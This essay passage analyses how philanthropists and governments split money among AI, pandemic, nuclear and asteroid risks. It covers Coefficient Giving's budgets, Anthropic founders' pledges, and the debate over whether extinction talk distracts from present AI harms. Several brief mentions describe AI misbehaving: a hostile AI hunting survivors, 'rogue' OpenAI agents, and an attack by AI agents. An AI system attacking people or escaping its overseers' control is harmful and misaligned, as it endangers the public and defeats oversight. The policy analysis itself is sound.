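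A large foundation may exhaust the best opportunities in one field and have to move on to the next. Spreading its money also protects it against mistakes about tractability. Suppose it controls all the spending and, as Ord's figures suggest, gives 74% to AI risk and 25% and 1% to two other risks, but AI risk turns out to be ten times less tractable than the others. With logarithmic returns, the mistake does as much damage as losing 45% of the budget. If the foundation had thought it equally likely that AI risk was as tractable as the others or ten times less so, its best division would have been 62%, 37% and 1%. The loss would then have been equivalent to only 27% of the budget if AI risk was less tractable, and about 4% if the risks were equally tractable.

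These losses also show how much better information is worth. One objection in the critique is that Ord doesn't compare the value of acting on risks with the value of studying them. A foundation with $1 billion to spend could justify paying tens of millions for research that reliably showed whether AI work was ten times less tractable than pandemic work. But research may not be able to show this, because nobody can observe how many catastrophes a grant has prevented.

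### General resilience

A funder can avoid choosing between risks by paying for things that would help after many kinds of disaster, such as food that people can produce without sunlight, stores of medicine, and records of essential knowledge. These strengthen the last of the three layers of defence in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' model, which Howes (2021) also uses in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*. If they made a global disaster caused by a pandemic or nuclear war a tenth less likely to end in extinction, they would reduce existential risk by about 0.34 percentage points on Ord's estimates. Work on AI would have to remove 3.4% of AI risk to do as much.

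The critique argues that probabilities for events that have never happened are unreliable, so it recommends resilience. It compares existential risk with the financial crisis of 2008, when banks that had relied on their own calculations needed rescuing. It advises bringing resilience up to an acceptable level, then reducing particular risks, and changing course when new evidence appears. The lesson from banking is sensible, but a funder can't avoid probabilities altogether, because the acceptable level of resilience depends on how likely a disaster is and whether the shelters and stores would work.

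This policy suits someone who thinks that the danger may come from an unexpected source and that some people would survive the initial disaster. It is a poor choice for someone who mainly fears a hostile AI system, because such a system could search for the survivors. The critique also admits that the policy treats the deaths of part of humanity as acceptable. A funder who cares mostly about people now alive should put prevention first.

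### Splitting by moral view

A funder may be more uncertain about ethics than about probabilities. Suppose a foundation is undecided between the view that only extinction matters and the view that any catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity matters. Under the first view, the superforecasters' extinction estimates imply spending 82% of the budget on AI, 2% on pandemics and 16% on nuclear war. Under the second, their catastrophe estimates imply 31% for AI, 12% for pandemics and 58% for nuclear war, if all such catastrophes are equally bad and equally tractable. If the foundation splits its money equally between the two views, it will spend about 56% on AI, 7% on pandemics and 37% on nuclear war.

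Rethink Priorities has built online tools for decisions of this kind. Its Moral Parliament Tool lets users divide seats among moral views and compare several procedures for turning those views into a budget. In its Portfolio Builder, users answer questions about their attitudes to risk and how quickly returns diminish. The tools help users find out which assumptions change the answer, but they can't supply the credences or cost-effectiveness figures that largely determine it.

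The procedure for combining moral views can matter as much as the credences in them. If the foundation maximised expected value across moral views, even a 1% credence in total utilitarianism could determine the whole budget, because that view counts trillions of future lives and the others count billions. The number of future lives cancels out when comparing two causes of extinction under one view, but not when dividing money between several views. Giving each view a fixed share of the budget prevents the one with the largest numbers from determining all of it. That makes sense for someone who doubts that the numbers are comparable across moral views, though it means passing up grants that look better in expectation.

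### Saving for later

Saving is worthwhile if the fund's returns and what the funder learns by waiting outweigh the good the money could do now. At 5% a year, a fund roughly doubles in fifteen years. If other people's spending on the risk grows by 10% a year, it will roughly quadruple in that time, and with logarithmic returns each dollar will do a quarter as much good. The doubled fund will then do only half as much good as the original sum would have done now, even before allowing for a catastrophe in the meantime. To justify the wait, the funder would have to learn enough to choose projects twice as good.

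Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years has a strong reason to spend on reducing AI risk now. Saving is easier to justify when a risk will last for centuries, or when a donor thinks dangerous AI is still far away and today's research will soon be obsolete. A funder can also hold back part of the money for emergencies, since an alarming incident may make governments willing to pass laws they had refused to consider.

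Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) discuss the opposite policy, borrowing. They argue that real interest rates should rise if people expect advanced AI soon, whether they expect it to make them rich or kill them, since neither group has much reason to save. If markets are underestimating how soon it will arrive, loans are too cheap, and philanthropists could borrow to do more good today. This requires philanthropists to know better than the market. If they are wrong, they will have to repay the loans with money they could have spent on later risks.

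## Where money and public attention have gone

When Greaves and MacAskill made their case for AI work in 2021, they wrote that Open Philanthropy, the largest foundation in the field, spent less than $30 million a year on it. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, expects to commit more than thirty times as much in 2026. That would cover the $1 billion that Greaves and MacAskill assumed would remove a hundredth of the risk from AI, although nobody can measure how much risk the money removes.

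### Philanthropy

The table shows the commitments reported in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The AI column covers technical safety research, security, and training people for the field.

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected for the full year) | Over $150 million (so far) |

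Coefficient gave between five and six times as much to AI as to biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025. But both budgets roughly doubled between those years, so it did not fund its AI work by cutting biosecurity.

Coefficient committed $352 million to AI in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, though a commitment can cover several years of spending. Its recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that it would give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes. About half of that is for global health charities, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated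 OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Adding AI and biosecurity already brings the total above $2 billion. Berger's figure may be lower because he was counting payments rather than commitments.

Most other private funders of AI safety are far smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, expects to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. AI developers and philanthropists have put just over $10 million into a joint fund since late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The OpenAI Foundation could be an exception. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but its programme includes curing diseases as well as making society more resilient to AI.

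Adding up announcements can count the same money twice. The research group FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025, but *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the donors, so those funders' own totals may include some of the same money.

Private funding for reducing nuclear risk has fallen. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the field's largest donors, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. A review had found little prospect of reaching its main goal, ending the production of material for nuclear weapons. Private donors now give very roughly $30 million a year, about what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2021. The growth of AI funding may be one reason no other donor fully replaced MacArthur, though AI was not why MacArthur left.

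### Governments and companies

Governments divide their money very differently. The government figures in this table are examples, not totals, and they are approximate.

| Risk | Private funding | Government funding |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Coefficient: over $1 billion expected in 2026 | UK AI Security Institute: £66 million a year |
| Pandemics | Coefficient: over $150 million so far in 2026 | US agency for vaccines and other medical defences: $1 billion a year |
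| Nuclear weapons | All donors: $30 million a year | US non-proliferation programmes: $2.5 billion a year |
| Asteroids | Very little | NASA's next asteroid-hunting telescope: $1.2 billion over the whole project |

Donors give most to AI and least to asteroids, while governments spend far more on nuclear weapons and pandemics than on AI safety. This is partly because AI is a newer problem, whereas governments have had eighty years to build nuclear agencies. The United States may soon spend more on AI. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft law from June 2026 that would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year.

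Government spending totals overstate how well these risks are covered. Non-proliferation programmes mostly secure dangerous material and catch smugglers, work that would not stop a war between two countries that already have thousands of warheads. Most spending on medical defences is for diseases that could never threaten the whole species.

Berger argues that AI safety suits philanthropy because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He adds that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. OpenAI called in two outside organisations to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and one of them, Redwood, depends on Coefficient's grants.

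The leading AI companies do not publish comparable figures for their safety work. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Public pledges are also an unreliable guide to spending. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence, and it disbanded the team ten months later. Corporate giving often goes to causes other than AI safety. The Next Web reports a $200 million commitment by Anthropic with the Gates Foundation and another of $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in charities. The first pays for uses of Claude such as screening vaccine candidates and helping farmers, according to Observer.

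### Critics' totals

Some critics think funding from donors explains why people fear AI. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump, blamed public distrust on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. She traces much of their money to a small group of donors.

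A total of $1 billion is plausible, since Coefficient alone committed $519 million to AI safety in 2024 and 2025. Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors dominate the field. But a total doesn't show that the groups caused the distrust. People also have other reasons to distrust AI, such as fear for their jobs.

The *New York Post* presented a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, as showing that "doomers" had spent $5.9 billion and had pledges of $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the newspaper's account deceptive. The $5.9 billion is close to the $7 billion that Coefficient has ever given to all causes, so much of it probably paid for things like malaria prevention. The pledged money cannot have paid for any campaign yet. The same report puts donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million,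 about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

### Organisations that moved towards AI

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, announced in 2025 that it would put most of its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought that AGI might arrive by 2030 and that too few people were preparing for it. It kept its existing articles on other problems online.

Forethought made a similar choice when it relaunched as a research organisation in 2025. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimated that the amount of intellectual work AI can do was growing more than twentyfold a year. They argued that people cannot just align a superintelligence and leave it to solve the remaining problems, because some will arise before it can help. The problems they list include AI-enabled dictatorships, new weapons and the treatment of digital minds.

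Coefficient's reasons for funding work on AI have changed over the past decade. Berger recalls that it first took an interest in AI because "it's a low probability, but a really big outcome". The head of its AI and biosecurity grants now says that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and cites rapid technical progress and AI companies' revenue. Coefficient also expects money given now to be worth more than money given in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. In the Observer article, Cari Tuna, who co-founded Coefficient with her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, adds that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful but no comparable incentives to make it safe.

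All these reasons concern how soon AI will arrive and how little others are doing about it, and none depends on how many people will live in the future. New beliefs about timing can explain why 80,000 Hours and Forethought moved from other existential risks to AI. A belief in a vast future can't explain the move, because both were already longtermist when they made it.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had studied many risks side by side, closed in April 2024, but not as part of this shift towards AI. The institute blamed growing administrative difficulties with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020 and later declined to renew the contracts of its remaining staff.

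Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* accuses the effective altruism movement of winning praise for its work on poverty and then turning to AI. The complaint is partly fair to 80,000 Hours, whose early readers came for advice on many causes. It fits Coefficient less well, since Coefficient is giving about as much to global health in 2026 as to AI safety. But Coefficient describes its $1 billion for global health as a one-off surge, so the balance may not last.

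### The fortunes of Anthropic's founders

The seven founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. When the company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Inshorts' *Anthropic's billionaire founders pledge to donate 80% of wealth* cites an estimate of about $3.7 billion for each founder in December 2025, which would have made the pledge worth about $21 billion. The pledge's value therefore grew more than fivefold within a year and could fall as quickly.

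Dario Amodei said the pledge was a response to the danger of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". His sister Daniela, another founder, told Fortune (2026) that philanthropy was part of how the founders thought the company should be run. Neither reason commits them to funding AI safety. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, remembers that as a student he discussed with Dario Amodei which charitable causes could do the most good. Charities for the very poor and for animals are hoping for a share of the pledged money.

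If the founders gave away a tenth of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Coefficient says it is helping its grantees grow now partly so that they can use such money well. It may also need other donors to maintain its own pace of giving. Good Ventures, the foundation that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's charitable money, had about $10 billion in November 2025, enough to last five years if it spent $2 billion a year and earned nothing.

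Anthropic has also promised a company fund 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the same valuation. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* points out that Anthropic will own this fund outright. Unlike a charitable foundation, it will not have to pay out a minimum share each year or publish its tax returns. In the same article, Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, warns that charities tend to change their programmes to suit the available funding, and other causes can suffer.

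Much of the new money will come from the companies that safety researchers are supposed to examine. A charity may hesitate to investigate Anthropic if it hopes for a grant from Anthropic's founders. The Next Web adds that if AI shares fall, the budget for independent scrutiny will fall too. Public money would be less exposed to both problems, though officials who want their country to lead in AI also have conflicts of interest.

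### The charge of distraction

Many critics of longtermism say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can care about both, and about the links between them. An individual can, but the critics also worry about who gets funding and who advises governments.

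Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make the most developed version of the charge in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They object that once someone multiplies a small probability of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, no violation of anyone's rights today can outweigh the result. They think this suits AI companies, which can present themselves as responsible by funding research on superintelligence while avoiding rules that would cost them money now. As an example of influence on lawmakers, they cite a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed an adviser in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

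Their objection to the arithmetic is fair against strong longtermism, but not against Shulman and Thornley, who justify spending on AI safety by the benefits to people alive today. Loi and colleagues also argue that rights violations can weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats. A longtermist could fund work on democracy for this reason. Coefficient funds some of this work in the United States, but Berger says it doesn't fund more because other donors already support the area.

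In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the race to build AGI to a group of ideologies, including longtermism and effective altruism, that they say inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction share the same project, and that both neglect the workers and minorities whom AI already harms. The origins of an idea don't show whether it is true. But Gebru and Torres also recommend building limited-purpose systems that people can test properly, instead of AGI, and someone who fears an AI takeover could support the same policy.

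CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) argues that longtermists overlook other threats, such as pandemics and climate change, which AI could help to reduce. This is wrong about pandemics for the main longtermist funders, whose biosecurity spending has grown about as fast as their AI spending. The criticism is stronger on climate change, which longtermists tend to rank lower.

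*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks into steps the charge that fear of extinction from AI takes effort away from present harms. One step is that this fear increases hype and investment in AI. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased investment, which then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the fear did attract investment, critics would still have to show that the investment reduced efforts to deal with present harms.

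Lawmakers' attention to extinction risk has been mixed. CEPS notes that the president of the European Commission mentioned extinction in a 2023 speech, but that the idea did not appear in the EU's AI Act, which regulates uses such as hiring. One of the nine forums on AI that US senators held in 2023 was about doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

Under the draft US law of 2026, people may have to give up some protection from present harms to get protection from catastrophe. The law would require outside audits of the most advanced AI systems for catastrophic risks, but would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Transformer reports that this could override some state protections for children, and that safety advocates disagree about whether the bargain is worthwhile. People can think about both problems at once,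 and the conflict here comes from the terms of a political deal.

### Experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such narratives distract individuals from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

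The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. The sample was large enough that a substantial drop would probably have shown up.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. In autumn 2026 polling from the pollster David Shor, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, 64% of American voters said that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected it to cause widespread job losses. Voters still ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime, although its importance to them had risen as much in one week as in the previous year.

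These results are weak evidence about budgets or laws. A survey participant can be very worried about everything, but a parliamentary committee has limited hearings and a foundation has limited money, so more for one problem may mean less for another. Reading a few headlines is also different from seeing months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulation an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can leave documented harms out of view.

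To answer that question, researchers would have to follow institutions over time. They could compare how much funders gave to work on bias or surveillance, or how many hours legislators spent on those issues, before and after extinction became a prominent topic. Hoes and Gilardi also asked only about AI, so their experiments can't show whether fear of AI makes people less concerned about pandemics or nuclear war.

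### Appeals to future generations

Most people do not share Parfit's view of extinction unless they are prompted to think about the future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, asked people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. In the basic version, about 23% of American participants agreed with Parfit that the difference between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller one. The share rose to about half when the question mentioned the long-run consequences, and to 77% when participants read that humanity would have a very long and much better future if it avoided extinction.

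Appeals to the future can therefore change what people think is at stake, but changing a judgement in a survey is easier than getting someone to act. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a climate change study by Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024), which tested eleven messages and exercises on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased support for climate policies the most, by 2.6%. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it the most, by 2.3%. Messages that aroused fear and other negative emotions increased information sharing the most, by 12.1%. None of the eleven increased the effort people put into a task that funded tree planting.

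On this evidence, neither kind of appeal is better for every purpose, and both have small effects on opinion. AI may be different, because many people hear that it could kill them within a decade, while they usually hear about climate change as a slower danger. Alexander's advice to tell people that they and everyone they know might die is reasonable for an audience that would reject longtermism. Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone attracted enormous attention in September 2026, but it came from an insider who was quitting his job, two months after a real attack by AI agents. Nobody can tell how much of the reaction was due to the present danger he described rather than to who he was.
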